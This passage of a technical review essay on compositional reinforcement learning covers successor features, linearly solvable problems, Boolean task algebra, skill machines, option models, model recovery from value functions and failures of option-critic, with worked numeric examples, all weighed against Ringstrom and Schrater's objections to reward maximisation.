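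They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach 4 targets and found that it got better at reaching 8 others it had never trained on. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already specified which locations might matter.

The method works with random outcomes, but the transition probabilities must stay the same. If someone blocked the left corridor, every prediction that relied on it would be wrong. The new reward must also be a weighted sum of the old features. A reward for collecting a red ball and then a blue one does not qualify unless a feature already records that order.

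### Solutions that add up exactly

In 2009 Emanuel Todorov showed that, for one class of problems, an agent can combine old solutions into the best solution to a new task. *Globally Optimal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Infante, Jonsson and Gómez, 2022) builds on this result.

In these problems, the world has default transition probabilities P(s′ | s), such as those of a random walk. The agent chooses its own probabilities π(s′ | s) directly, but it pays a penalty for departing from the default:

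λ Σ π(s′ | s) log [π(s′ | s) / P(s′ | s)]

The number λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Working out the best choice of π by calculus removes the maximum from the Bellman equation. If we write z(s) = exp(v(s)/λ), what remains is

z(s) = exp(R(s)/λ) Σ P(s′ | s) z(s′)

Because this equation is linear, the solutions to two tasks can be combined if the tasks have the same default probabilities and step rewards and differ only in the reward for finishing in each place. Any weighted sum of their z values solves the task whose exponentiated final rewards are the same weighted sum of theirs.

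Suppose λ = 1 and a room has two exits. The agent has learned one task in which only the first exit is open and another in which only the second is, with no reward or charge for leaving. From where it stands, the exponentiated values are 0.2 and 0.5, so the plain values are their logarithms, −1.61 and −0.69. Now both exits open, each with a charge of 0.69. Since exp(−0.69) is 0.5, the new task gives each old one a weight of one half:

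z = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

The true value is log 0.35 = −1.05. Averaging the plain values would incorrectly give −1.15. Committing to the better exit would be worth only −1.39 after including its penalty. The agent does better than that because it can leave by whichever exit its default movements bring it close to, which reduces the penalty for steering.

Infante and colleagues use this rule to build a hierarchy. They divide a world into regions, such as rooms, and solve one small task for each way out of a room. The value of any square is then

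z(s) = Σ z(exit k) zₖ(s)

where zₖ(s) is the solution for leaving by exit k. The value of each exit depends on what lies beyond it, so the agent solves a separate set of equations that links all the exits. Infante and colleagues prove that the result is the best policy for the whole world, whereas most hierarchical methods find only the best policy that their options allow.

When rooms are alike, the agent can use the same solutions in each. In a grid of 10 by 10 rooms with 25 squares each, it stores 125 values for one typical room and 361 for the exits. These 486 numbers give the value of all 2,500 squares. With four rooms, the method saves no storage because it needs 134 numbers for 100 squares.

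In experiments on grids of up to 64 rooms and a taxi task with up to 1,608 states, the hierarchical learner needed fewer samples than a learner without a hierarchy or one that used ordinary options. The options learner needed more because its higher level learned early on from options that still performed badly, and it took a long time to recover.

The method's weakness is that it assumes the agent can directly change the probabilities of outcomes. If the corridor's lock opens 80% of the time by default, the agent can make it open every time but incurs a penalty of log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. A real robot usually can't do this. Designers can approximate ordinary problems with linearly solvable ones, but the exact result then applies only to the approximation.

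### AND, OR and NOT

Weighted sums can express "leave by either exit", but not "collect something that is both blue and square". *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) shows how to combine tasks using "and", "or" and "not".

Ordinary values are not enough to combine solved tasks into new behaviour. Suppose an agent stands in the bottom right of four rooms and has solved two tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left ones. Its value for "top" describes the trip to the top right, and its value for "left" describes the trip to the bottom left. Neither value contains information about the top left, the only room that satisfies both tasks.

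Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use an extended value function, Q̄(s, g, a), which has a separate value for every goal g that the agent might pursue. A large penalty for finishing at any other goal makes the agent learn how to reach each one, including those the current task does not want. It can then combine tasks goal by goal:

- AND takes the smaller of the two values.
- OR takes the larger.
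- NOT adds the value the goal would have if the task wanted it to the value it would have if the task did not, and subtracts the current value.

In the table, each step subtracts 0.1 from the return, finishing in a wanted room adds 2, and finishing in an unwanted room subtracts another 0.1. The agent is 5 steps from the centre of its own room, 10 from the centre of each neighbouring room and 15 from the centre of the top-left room.

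| Room | Top | Left | Top and left | Top or left | Not top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| Top right | 1.0 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Bottom left | −1.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom right | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.5 |

The agent heads for the room with the highest number in the relevant column. For "top and left", that is the top-left room, even though it is the furthest away.

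The agent can solve all 16 logical combinations of these two tasks with no further learning. In a version with 40 goals, Nangue Tasse and colleagues needed 7 base tasks, while an earlier method that could only combine tasks with OR needed 40. Each extended value function took more samples to learn than an ordinary one. The team also trained an agent on images from a simple video game to do two separate tasks, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. It could then collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both, without more training.

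The proof requires that the outcome of every action is certain, and that all tasks share the same world and differ only in their rewards at the goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that breaking these conditions did little harm in their tests.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that each room in the table has only two possible values, one for tasks where it is a desired goal and one for tasks where it is not. The agent can therefore learn just two extended value functions, one for the task where every goal is desired and one for the task where none is, and take each goal's value from the appropriate function. Logic is needed only to determine which goals are desired. In their experiments, learning additional base tasks did not improve the final policies.

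This makes the method more efficient, but it also shows where the compositionality comes from. The agent stores one solution for each goal, and a new task only selects among them. With 16 goals, the stored solutions cover 65,536 possible tasks, but the agent never has to work out a new way of moving.

This approach can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent has three moves. The first reaches goal A with probability 0.6, the second reaches goal B with probability 0.6, and the third reaches either A or B, each with probability 0.5. The third move always achieves "A or B", but an agent that takes the larger of the two separate values scores it at only 0.5, so it chooses one of the others. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every non-empty set of goals can require a different best action. With 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets, so no small library of policies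 can cover them all by taking maximums or weighted averages of their values. An agent with option kernels would have the same problem if it had learned only options for reaching A and for reaching B, because neither option uses the third move.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested their method and the original method in a 16-goal world where the agent sometimes slipped when it moved. Both stayed close to the best possible return when slips were rare. As the probability of slipping rose towards 0.5, both fell below it, and the original fell further. The methods can therefore still be useful when actions have random outcomes, but they are no longer guaranteed to find the best policy.

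In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) allow random outcomes and rewards anywhere in the world, and derive limits on the new task's value instead of the exact number. The true value is at least the larger of the two old values for OR, and at most the smaller for AND. In the example above, the OR rule guarantees that the third move is worth at least 0.5, and its true value is 1. Finding an upper limit for OR or a lower limit for AND requires further learning. They also derive a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by acting on the combined values immediately.

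An agent can also learn the rule for combining skills. Sahni, Tejani and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compose Skills*, trained six networks to collect or evade objects of three colours, then trained a further layer to combine their outputs. On combinations it had not been trained on, the system earned an average reward of 0.79 for collecting red or blue, 0.53 for collecting red and then green, and 0.45 for collecting blue while evading green. It earned only 0.01 for collecting red while evading both other colours, which required applying the learned combination twice. The method needs no formula for combining values, but it does not guarantee that the combined behaviour will perform well.

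### Writing the task as a small automaton

Many tasks have steps that must be done in order, such as getting the key before opening the door. A reward machine describes such a task as a small automaton, which is a set of stages with rules for moving between them. For the corridor, the first stage ends when the agent has the key, the second when the door is open, and the third when the agent reaches the goal, which earns a reward of 1. The machine uses a labelling function to determine which of these facts are true in each state of the world.

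The agent's state then consists of its situation in the world and its current stage, so a reward that depends on earlier events becomes an ordinary Markov reward. But the agent still has to learn each new task.

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) removes that step by attaching a logical combination of learned skills to each stage. In its example, a robot must go to a green button and then to a red cylinder without entering a blue region. The robot has learned a skill for reaching each of the three. It can't just chain the skills for the button and the cylinder, because either route might cross a blue region. The skill machine instead uses "button and not blue" for the first stage and "cylinder and not blue" for the second. This requires each skill to also record whether the robot has entered a blue region on the way.

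The designer writes the task in a formal language for statements about time, with words such as "eventually", "always" and "until". Software translates the task into a reward machine, and the agent plans over its few stages and chooses a skill for each. A person can easily read this part of the plan because each stage is described in terms the designer chose.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the agent will complete the task and respect its constraints as long as the necessary goals are reachable, but not that it will take the best route. It might go to the nearest button when a slightly further one is much closer to the cylinder. More training can correct this. The proof again assumes that the outcome of each action is certain, and someone has to supply the labels for buttons, cylinders and regions.

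Skill machines reportedly achieved near-optimal behaviour without further training in a grid world, a video game and a simulated robot with 60 sensor readings. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof later tested them on four tasks in an office grid world, such as delivering coffee while avoiding the decorations. Agents with only two extended value functions learned to complete the tasks about as quickly as agents that also learned extra base tasks.

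### Mixing rewards in NetHack

All these experiments used fairly small worlds. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) instead used NetHack, a dungeon game that takes successful human players tens of thousands of turns. The agent has five rewards, for revealing new parts of the map, returning to an earlier level, improving its armour, eating and gaining experience. A controller chooses a weight for each reward and a duration of 1 to 128 steps. A lower-level policy then acts to maximise the weighted sum until the controller chooses again.

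The weights play the same role as in successor features, but this agent does not combine finished solutions. The controller and the lower-level policy learn together, and the policy must train on many different mixtures. But the method works with a large neural network and does not need exact values.

Matthews and colleagues trained the agent for 40 billion steps. It learned more slowly than the alternatives at first, but overtook them after about 5 billion steps. It found the entrance to Sokoban, a side branch that the player can enter only by going back up, in just a few per cent of games, but this was about twice as often as the next best agent. Adding rewards generally helped it, but made an otherwise similar agent that could follow only one reward at a time perform worse.

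The improvement seems to come from better exploration rather than longer-term planning. Changing how heavily the controller discounted the future made little difference, and even a controller that discounted it heavily outperformed an ordinary agent that discounted it much less. So the experiment shows that mixing rewards can help in a large world, but it provides little evidence about whether values for separate subtasks can be combined into a long plan. Matthews and colleagues knew of no AI agent that had beaten the game.

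### Testing Ringstrom and Schrater's objection

Ringstrom and Schrater object that the values of separate options do not add up. They also claim that no known hierarchical decomposition of value functions can solve a sparse-reward problem "at the scale of Zelda", a series of adventure games, even with a perfect description of how the game works. They acknowledge smaller successes but argue that these depend on narrow restrictions on rewards or costs.

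| Method | What a new task may change | Random outcomes | Guarantee without further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features | weights of known features | allowed | at least as good as every stored policy |
| Linearly solvable problems | rewards at the exits | allowed, but the agent can override them at a price | best policy |
| Boolean task algebra | which goals the task wants | not allowed | best policy |
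| Skill machines | goals, their order and constraints | not allowed | completes the task |
| Adamczyk and colleagues' limits | reward, as a suitable function of old rewards | allowed | limited loss |

Ringstrom and Schrater already make an exception for problems in which actions have deterministic outcomes and values are sums of costs, so the exact results for Boolean task algebra do not contradict them. Linearly solvable problems are a stronger counterexample. Infante and colleagues combine values from separate rooms into the true values for the whole world, so there is no general barrier to combining value functions. But their method uses weighted sums of exponentiated values and depends on the agent having unusual control over transition probabilities.

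All these methods require a world whose rules stay the same, and none has fully removed that restriction. Infante and colleagues come closest, because a designer can add another room of a familiar type and the agent can reuse what it knows about moving through it, although it must update the values of the exits.

Researchers have loosened other restrictions, usually with drawbacks. Barreto and colleagues' agents could learn their own features, but still needed practice on tasks from the same family. Adamczyk and colleagues removed the requirements for deterministic outcomes and goal-only rewards, but their method is no longer exact. The proof by Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggests that a better formula will not restore exactness in general, because the agent may not have practised the behaviour that the new task needs.

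The claim about Zelda therefore still stands. The exact methods have worked in much smaller worlds, and the NetHack agent worked in a large one only by training on mixtures of rewards. But this is weak evidence against reward maximisation in particular, since Ringstrom and Schrater's own method has not solved a problem on that scale either.

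## Is the loss caused by the objective or by what the agent stores?

Ringstrom and Schrater's agent differs from an ordinary reward-maximising agent in two ways. It maximises feasibility, the probability of achieving a goal without violating a constraint, and it stores an option kernel for every skill. Ringstrom and Schrater attribute its advantages to giving up reward. But if the advantages come from the kernels, an agent could store the kernels and still maximise reward.

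### Feasibility as a reward

Most reinforcement learning uses the same discount factor at every step. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets the discount vary with the transition. If it depends on the state and action, the Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ(s, a) Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Replacing r with f₁, the probability of succeeding now, and γ with f₂, the probability of being able to carry on, gives the feasibility equation. For the sticky lock that sometimes snaps the key, each attempt has a reward of 0.72 and a discount of 0.18, so the value is 0.88, the same as the feasibility.

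Maximising feasibility is also a special case of maximising a more familiar reward. Suppose the agent receives 1 if the door opens with the key intact and 0 otherwise, the episode ends when the door opens or the key snaps, and there is no discounting. The total reward is then always 0 or 1, so maximising its expected value maximises the probability of success.

Control engineers call this the reach-avoid problem. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines it as maximising the probability of reaching a target set by a deadline while staying in a safe set until then. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) derives a value function that equals this probability and satisfies a Bellman equation, assuming the system is certain to eventually reach the target or leave the safe set.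 *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (2014) points out that the reach-avoid calculation multiplies as well as adds, while most results in dynamic programming concern sums of costs. White's variable discount provides the multiplication.

In a finite world, an agent with a discount factor close enough to 1 also uses speed only to break ties, as Ringstrom and Schrater's agent does, but the factor may have to be extremely close to 1. For example, the thousand-step route has a 91% chance of success and the two-step route has a 90% chance. An agent that earns 1 for success takes the two-step route at γ = 0.9999 and the thousand-step route at γ = 0.99999.

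Feasibility also loses information, much as value does. In the earlier example of two skills for reaching a hut, skill A always arrives at time 4 and skill B arrives at time 2 with probability 0.81, so their feasibilities are 1 and 0.81. An agent that kept only these numbers and had water for three steps would choose skill A and always fail. Keeping the kernels would let it choose skill B, whereas removing the reward would not.

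The kernel contains more information than the value. Ringstrom and Schrater show how to calculate an option's value from its kernel, for any discount factor and any reward that depends on where the option ends:

v(x) = Σ η(x_f, t | x) γᵗ r(x_f)

A kernel cannot be recovered from a single value, because many kernels produce the same sum. Values at several discount factors give more information. The two skills have equal values at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.8 the values are 0.41 for skill A and 0.52 for skill B, and at 0.95 they are 0.81 and 0.73. Values at enough discount factors would determine the probability of arriving at each time. An agent with the same goal can therefore keep or lose the timing, depending on what it stores.

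### Chaining options that carry reward

Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, write the two parts of an option model as R, the discounted reward collected on the way, and P, the discounted probability of ending in each state. If the agent follows option 1 and then option 2, the model of the pair is

R₁₂ = R₁ + P₁R₂

P₁₂ = P₁P₂

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, a meal at the hut is worth 1, and the view from the summit is worth 10. Skill B reaches the hut with a discounted probability of 0.656, so R₁ is also 0.656. The climb takes one step with probability 0.5 and three steps with probability 0.4, so its value from the hut is 10 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9³) = 7.42. The whole trip is worth 0.656 + 0.656 × 7.42 = 5.52. Adding R₁ to the value of the climb would give 8.07, because that counts the climb as if the agent always reached the hut instantly.

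The first option's transition model, P₁, links it to the second by determining how often the second option starts, where it starts and how late. Ringstrom and Schrater are right that the values of separate options cannot simply be added together, but an agent that stores a transition model P alongside the reward model R can still chain options and maximise reward. It loses only the timing, because P combines each option's duration and probability into one number. Storing a separate probability for each duration would turn P into an option kernel.

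Silver and Ciosek also use these equations to build options out of other options. Their algorithm works on many subgoals at once, and it can use the unfinished options for all the other subgoals while improving the option for one. They prove that it finds the best policy for the main reward when the single actions are among its building blocks. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and on grids of rooms nested within larger rooms. The table gives the number of rounds of planning.

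| Problem | Single actions only | Options built once, then fixed | Options built from options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 discs | 4,096 | 1,142 | 13 |
| 8 discs, 40% of moves go wrong | 763 | 335 | 54 |
| Four levels of rooms | 214 | 65 | 24 |
| Four levels of rooms, 5% of moves fail | 239 | 95 | 33 |

These figures overstate the saving, because each round takes more computation. In the noisy eight-disc puzzle, updates per state fell only from 10,059 to 6,858, and each update also took more computation. The researchers supplied the rules of the puzzle and the subgoals, such as putting a particular disc on a particular peg. Even so, the planner composed skills over many levels while maximising reward.

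The expression R₁ + P₁v can also be read as a rule that turns the values of the places where an option ends into values of the places where it starts. Unlike bare values, such rules can be chained. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) extends this idea to components that run side by side or feed back into themselves. Zhang proves that replacing a component with a nearly equivalent one changes the value of the whole system by a limited amount, provided the system uses the component only once and every loop involves discounting. This is a form of modularity for ordinary discounted reward, although the paper is purely theoretical.

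Costs are easier to chain than rewards, as Ringstrom and Schrater accept for worlds where each action has only one possible outcome. This exception still partly holds when outcomes are random. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (Boock, Akgül and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that predicts the expected number of steps from one state to another. The shortest expected time from A to C is never more than the shortest expected time from A to B plus the shortest expected time from B to C, so a planner can search for a route by adding up local predictions. The method learned these times from recorded runs through mazes and outperformed earlier methods of the same kind.

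The sum is exact only under stricter conditions. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) proves that a chain of options minimises the total cost if every successful run passes through the same landmarks in the same order, and each option accounts for how its arrival time affects the rest of the journey. Both approaches assume that the agent is certain to reach its goal. Skill B violates this assumption because it sometimes ends in a ravine, which makes its expected time to the hut infinite.

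### Adding water to the state

Values can also distinguish the two skills if the state includes a clock. With a reward of 1 for reaching the hut in time, the starting point has a value of 0.81 if the deadline is time 2 or 3, and 1 if the deadline is later. The agent picks skill B when time is short and skill A otherwise. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses this kind of value function, which gives the highest probability of success in the time remaining.

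The drawback is the large number of states, as in the honey badger's world. With 100 squares, 11 water levels and three yes-or-no records of the task, that world has 8,800 states. Ten more records would bring the total to about 9 million.

Factorisation avoids this as long as the water left after each option depends only on the starting level and the length of the journey. Suppose there are three items and a lake, with one option for reaching each, and every option finishes within 20 steps. Storing the probability of success at each step from each of 100 squares takes 4 × 100 × 20 = 8,000 numbers, which saves little, if anything. With ten more items, it takes only 28,000. However, much of the work has moved from storage to search, because the planner must still choose among more than six billion possible orders for fetching the 13 items.

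The factorisation depends on the world's transition probabilities and the agent's policy. An agent that learned to walk to each item for a reward could also use the factorisation if it stored how long each walk takes.

Planning with separate skills can also miss the best behaviour. Ringstrom and Schrater build one option per destination by maximising feasibility on the map alone. For the hut, their method would choose skill A because it never fails. An agent with three steps of water would reject the hut as unreachable, although skill B would reach it 81% of the time. An agent using a value function over both position and water would not make this mistake.

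White's experiments show a similar problem in an agent trained on reward. A simulated taxi receives a penalty for turning, and the penalty doubles once it has a passenger. When the discount dropped to 0 at the pickup, the taxi learned to reach the passenger with as few turns as possible, but it was then facing the wrong way and finished with a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, it partly accounted for the rest of the journey and scored −7.7. A skill that ignores what happens after it finishes is easier to reuse, but it may not be the best one for the whole task.

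### Recovering the world from many values

If an agent trained on reward has not stored a model of the world, an engineer may still be able to reconstruct one from its values. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study agents trained on many rewards, which they call goals. For each goal g, an agent with exact action values satisfies

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g) ]

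Reinforcement learning normally treats the transition probabilities P as fixed and looks for Q, but Letcher and colleagues treat Q as known and solve for P, using one equation from each goal.

Suppose an action can lead only to states X, Y and Z, for which the part in square brackets is 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the action value is 0.8. If outcomes are certain, the action must lead to Y. If they are random, it could also lead to X and Z half the time each. A second goal can distinguish these cases. For example, if the part in square brackets is 0.5, 1 and 0.5 for that goal, and the action value is 0.5, the action never leads to Y. Given the values for the first goal, it must then lead to X and Z equally often.

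Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a finite, deterministic world, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. The exceptions include many sparse rewards. In the corridor, standing on square 3 with the key and a locked door is worth 0.81, and so is standing on square 2 with the key and an open door. So we can't tell from the values whether stepping left from square 3 after opening the door takes the agent to square 2 or locks the door again. Adding random noise to the reward of every state almost certainly removes such ties.

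When outcomes are random, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. If every action has at most N possible outcomes, 2N − 1 suitable goals are enough, or N − 1 if the engineer knows which outcomes are possible. Different goals are essential because, as Letcher and colleagues prove, in some worlds with a single reward even the values for every policy and every discount factor do not determine the transition probabilities.

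Their method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the transition model and adjusts it until the Bellman equation fits the agent's values. They first tried it on a grid of four rooms. One goal was enough to recover the transition model almost perfectly when moves were deterministic, four when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

They then trained agents to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The learned action values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside this model performed almost optimally when asked to reach a position twice as far away as any in training, match a given pair of joint angles or rotate at a given speed, although the original agent had practised only fingertip positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned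 more reward contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

In another test, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill. One agent trained on target positions and another on target speeds. The models recovered from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

These results weaken Ringstrom and Schrater's claim that value functions provide no useful information once the policy is known. One value function may be uninformative, but several together can contain the whole transition model, from which an engineer could calculate the option kernel for any policy. However, P-learning needs the agent's action values, policies and reward functions. Letcher and colleagues did not cover partially observed worlds or agents that do not learn action values, and they did not test the method in very large finite worlds. For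 continuous worlds with random outcomes, their proofs apply only to agents that follow the same policy for every goal.

### Recovering the world from actions alone

Many agents learn a policy without learning action values. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks what an observer could work out if they knew only the best actions, but knew them for every reward of a certain type.

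If rewards depend only on the current state, an agent can make the same choices in different worlds. One of Batra's examples has two states and two actions, a and b. Taking b in the first state leads to the second state 60% of the time in one world and 50% of the time in another. In both worlds, b is more likely than a to lead to the second state, wherever the agent starts. The agent therefore chooses b whenever the second state has the higher reward, and we can't tell from its choices which probability is the true one.

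Rewards that also depend on the action reveal more, including how much better one action is than another under any fixed policy, but they still leave a continuous range of possible worlds. If every state has two actions and every transition is possible, this range has half as many dimensions as the full set of transition models.

When rewards depend on the next state, an observer can usually work out the exact transition probabilities from the agent's choices, because these rewards work like bets. Suppose action b in the first state earns 1 if it leads to the second state and loses 1.2 otherwise, and everything else earns 0. The agent should choose b if it leads to the second state 60% of the time, but not if it does so 50% of the time. By varying the stakes, an observer can find the probability. This doesn't work for some states with only one action, because the agent makes no choice there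 that could reveal what it expects.

This matters for interpretability because an agent can choose the right action for every reward of a given type without its choices revealing how likely each outcome is. An engineer who must keep risk below a legal limit needs to know that probability. Batra's positive result is also hard to use in practice because it requires the exact best actions for every possible reward of the relevant type, and an observer usually sees only a few tasks.

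### Models that predict where a policy leads

An agent can also learn long-range predictions directly. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) starts with a collection of trained policies and learns a model that predicts where each one will take the agent. The model generates a possible state after a random number of steps, without generating the states in between. With a discount factor of γ, the process stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, so γ = 0.99 gives an average of 100 steps.

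To evaluate one policy followed by another, the planner draws a state S₁ from the first policy's model, then starts the second policy's model from there and draws S₂. If the agent switches policies with probability α at each step, the estimated value is

Q ≈ [ w₁ r(S₁) + w₂ r(S₂) ] / (1 − γ)

where β = γ(1 − α), w₁ = (1 − γ)/(1 − β) and w₂ = (γ − β)/(1 − β). The first prediction uses β as its discount factor, because the first policy stops when either the process ends or the agent switches. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the weights are about 0.09 and 0.91. The second policy counts for much more because the agent follows it for most of the time. Farebrother and colleagues prove that the average of such estimates equals the true value if the models are exact, for any reward and any number of policies.

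They tested the method on simulated navigation and object handling. The agents could plan for new tasks without further training, and on long tasks they outperformed planning with single actions by a relative average of 200%. Small errors usually build up when a model predicts far ahead, so the researchers also trained the short-range and long-range predictions to agree.

The models are a version of the successor representation. Ringstrom and Schrater say successor representations cannot be combined across skills, but Farebrother and colleagues show that they can be if each prediction uses the right discount factor and the agent switches policies at random times. The combined prediction gives correct expected rewards and average visits to each state. Unlike an option kernel, it does not record when a skill ended or whether it succeeded, so it could not directly give the chance of reaching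 the hut before the water runs out. It still lets an agent reuse its skills on large continuous problems while maximising whatever reward the new task provides.

### Ringstrom and Schrater's reply

Ringstrom and Schrater could accept all of this and still argue that the objective matters. Feasibility is a special kind of reward because it is given for one definite event, after which the option ends. A reward that sums coins, penalties and fuel costs over a whole run does not by itself separate success from failure. Someone has to decide which events count before an option kernel can record anything, and goal and constraint functions force the designer to do this at the start.

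One could also argue that an agent with one fixed task can choose its actions from values alone, so its objective doesn't directly require it to store a kernel. Silver and Ciosek's planner stores transition models because its designers chose to include them, and P-learning recovers a model only after training on enough goals and a separate calculation. Ringstrom and Schrater's equations, by contrast, produce the kernel as part of solving the task.

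This is a good argument for their method as a design, but it is weaker than their original claim that reward maximisation conflicts with the three properties. An agent can maximise reward and also store what it needs to chain its skills and predict their outcomes. The conflict arises when the agent stores only the values for a single reward.

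## Do reusable parts appear when a network is trained on reward alone?

Some planners can chain skills while maximising reward because their designers decided what the agent should record about each skill. The training claim is about what happens when designers leave that decision to training. Researchers can test it by giving a network room for several parts, training it on reward, and checking whether the parts learn different jobs.

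### Learning options from the task reward

The most direct test is option-critic, the method whose options looked partly random in Sutton's comparison. In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016), the designer specifies only the number of options. The agent learns each option's policy and stopping rule at the same time as the higher-level policy, with no subgoals or extra rewards.

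The policies learn in the usual way, by making an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. The stopping rule needs a separate calculation. Suppose the agent arrives in state s while following option ω, and β is the probability that the option stops there. The value of arriving is

U(ω, s) = (1 − β) Q(s, ω) + β V(s)

where Q(s, ω) is the value of carrying on with the option and V(s) is the value of choosing afresh. Training therefore raises β wherever a fresh choice is worth more than carrying on, and lowers it wherever a fresh choice is worth less. If carrying on is worth 0.6 and choosing afresh is worth 0.7, raising β from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the value of arriving from 0.62 to 0.63.

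The first results looked promising. In a grid of four rooms, Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, and option-critic recovered faster than two learners without options. Agents with four or eight options tended to end an option near doorways, although the researchers had not marked doorways as important. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for going up and the other for going down.

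### One-step options and options that take over

In the Atari games, however, options became shorter as training went on, and Bacon and colleagues had to intervene. If the higher-level policy always picks the best option, V(s) is the highest of the options' values. Continuing the current option is then never worth more than choosing again, so training raises the termination probability β wherever the current option is not the best and never lowers it. An agent that ends its option after every step loses nothing, since it can pick the same option again. Bacon and colleagues note that theory predicts this shortening, because single actions are enough to solve any such problem.

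Sometimes a single option takes over instead. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes this to the same stopping rule, which suppresses an option that looks worse before the agent has explored what it might be good for. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) shows a path on which the agent follows one option in every state.

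Both failures turn option-critic back into ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent whose options all last one step is in effect choosing single actions, and an option that never stops is one policy for the whole task. Options can also become near-copies of one another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this as a pitfall of learning options end to end.

### Charging for each switch

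The best-known fix, from *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017), subtracts a deliberation cost η from the reward whenever the agent ends an option, to represent the time and computation that a new decision takes. With a discount factor of 0.99, an option that continues with probability 0.9 at each step loses about a ninth as much reward per step to this cost as an option that always stops after one step.

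In the stopping rule, the cost acts as a margin. An option becomes less likely to stop wherever

Q(s, ω) − V(s) + η > 0

If the current option has a value of 0.695 and the best one 0.7, the agent would normally learn to end the current option. With a margin of η = 0.01, it learns to continue, because switching would gain only 0.005. Bacon and colleagues had already used a margin of 0.01 to make their options last longer, but they did not interpret it as a penalty for making a decision.

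Harb and colleagues examined the effect in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Without the cost, the probability of stopping an option rose quickly to 100%. With it, the agent kept each option for long stretches and switched at intersections, where it had a decision to make. One setting of the cost also raised the final score in all four games they tested, from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. But results varied a lot between settings, and one variant scored 0 in Hero.

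Option-critic's failure shows that the task reward can be the same whether an agent uses one long option or many short ones, so something else has to determine which it learns. It doesn't show that reward maximisation rules out lasting skills, because an agent with a deliberation cost still maximises a single number. The deliberation cost favours options that last, but a lasting option isn't necessarily one the agent can reuse. Harb and colleagues measured scores and durations within each game and did not try the options in a different one.

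*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* targets a different failure by adding a reward for options that behave differently from one another and a new rule for when an option stops. These are also extra objectives, chosen by people who already know they want several distinct skills.

### Skills or spare copies

In option-critic's best-known result, agents with more options reach the goal faster. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, found an explanation other than the benefit of dividing behaviour into parts. They first showed that the improvement did not depend on options lasting longer than one action. In a version of the four rooms where each step gives a reward of −1, agents with learned stopping rules took an average of 963 steps to reach the goal with one option and 117 with eight. When every option was forced to stop after one step, the averages were 963 and 123.

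Liu and Jing traced it to a flaw in how each option learns. With the original settings, the algorithm multiplies every estimated advantage by 250 before adjusting the policy. Suppose an option starts with four equally likely actions, and the first one it tries seems better than expected by just 0.032. That action's probability jumps to about 99.9%. The agent then almost never tries the other three, so it has little chance of discovering that the first was a mistake. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis.

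In the hardest version of the task, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options the agent had. But different options got stuck in different states, so the extra options served as backups. The share of states in which every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

If this is right, fixing the flaw should remove the benefit of having more options. In a second experiment, which used the original reward for reaching the goal, Liu and Jing paused training halfway and then continued with two copies of the agent. One copy trained as before, and the other took a random action 10% of the time. They then tested both copies without random actions inside the options.

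| Number of options | Steps to goal, trained as before | Steps to goal, trained with random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 55 |
| 2 | 153 | 67 |
| 4 | 79 | 69 |
| 8 | 56 | 60 |

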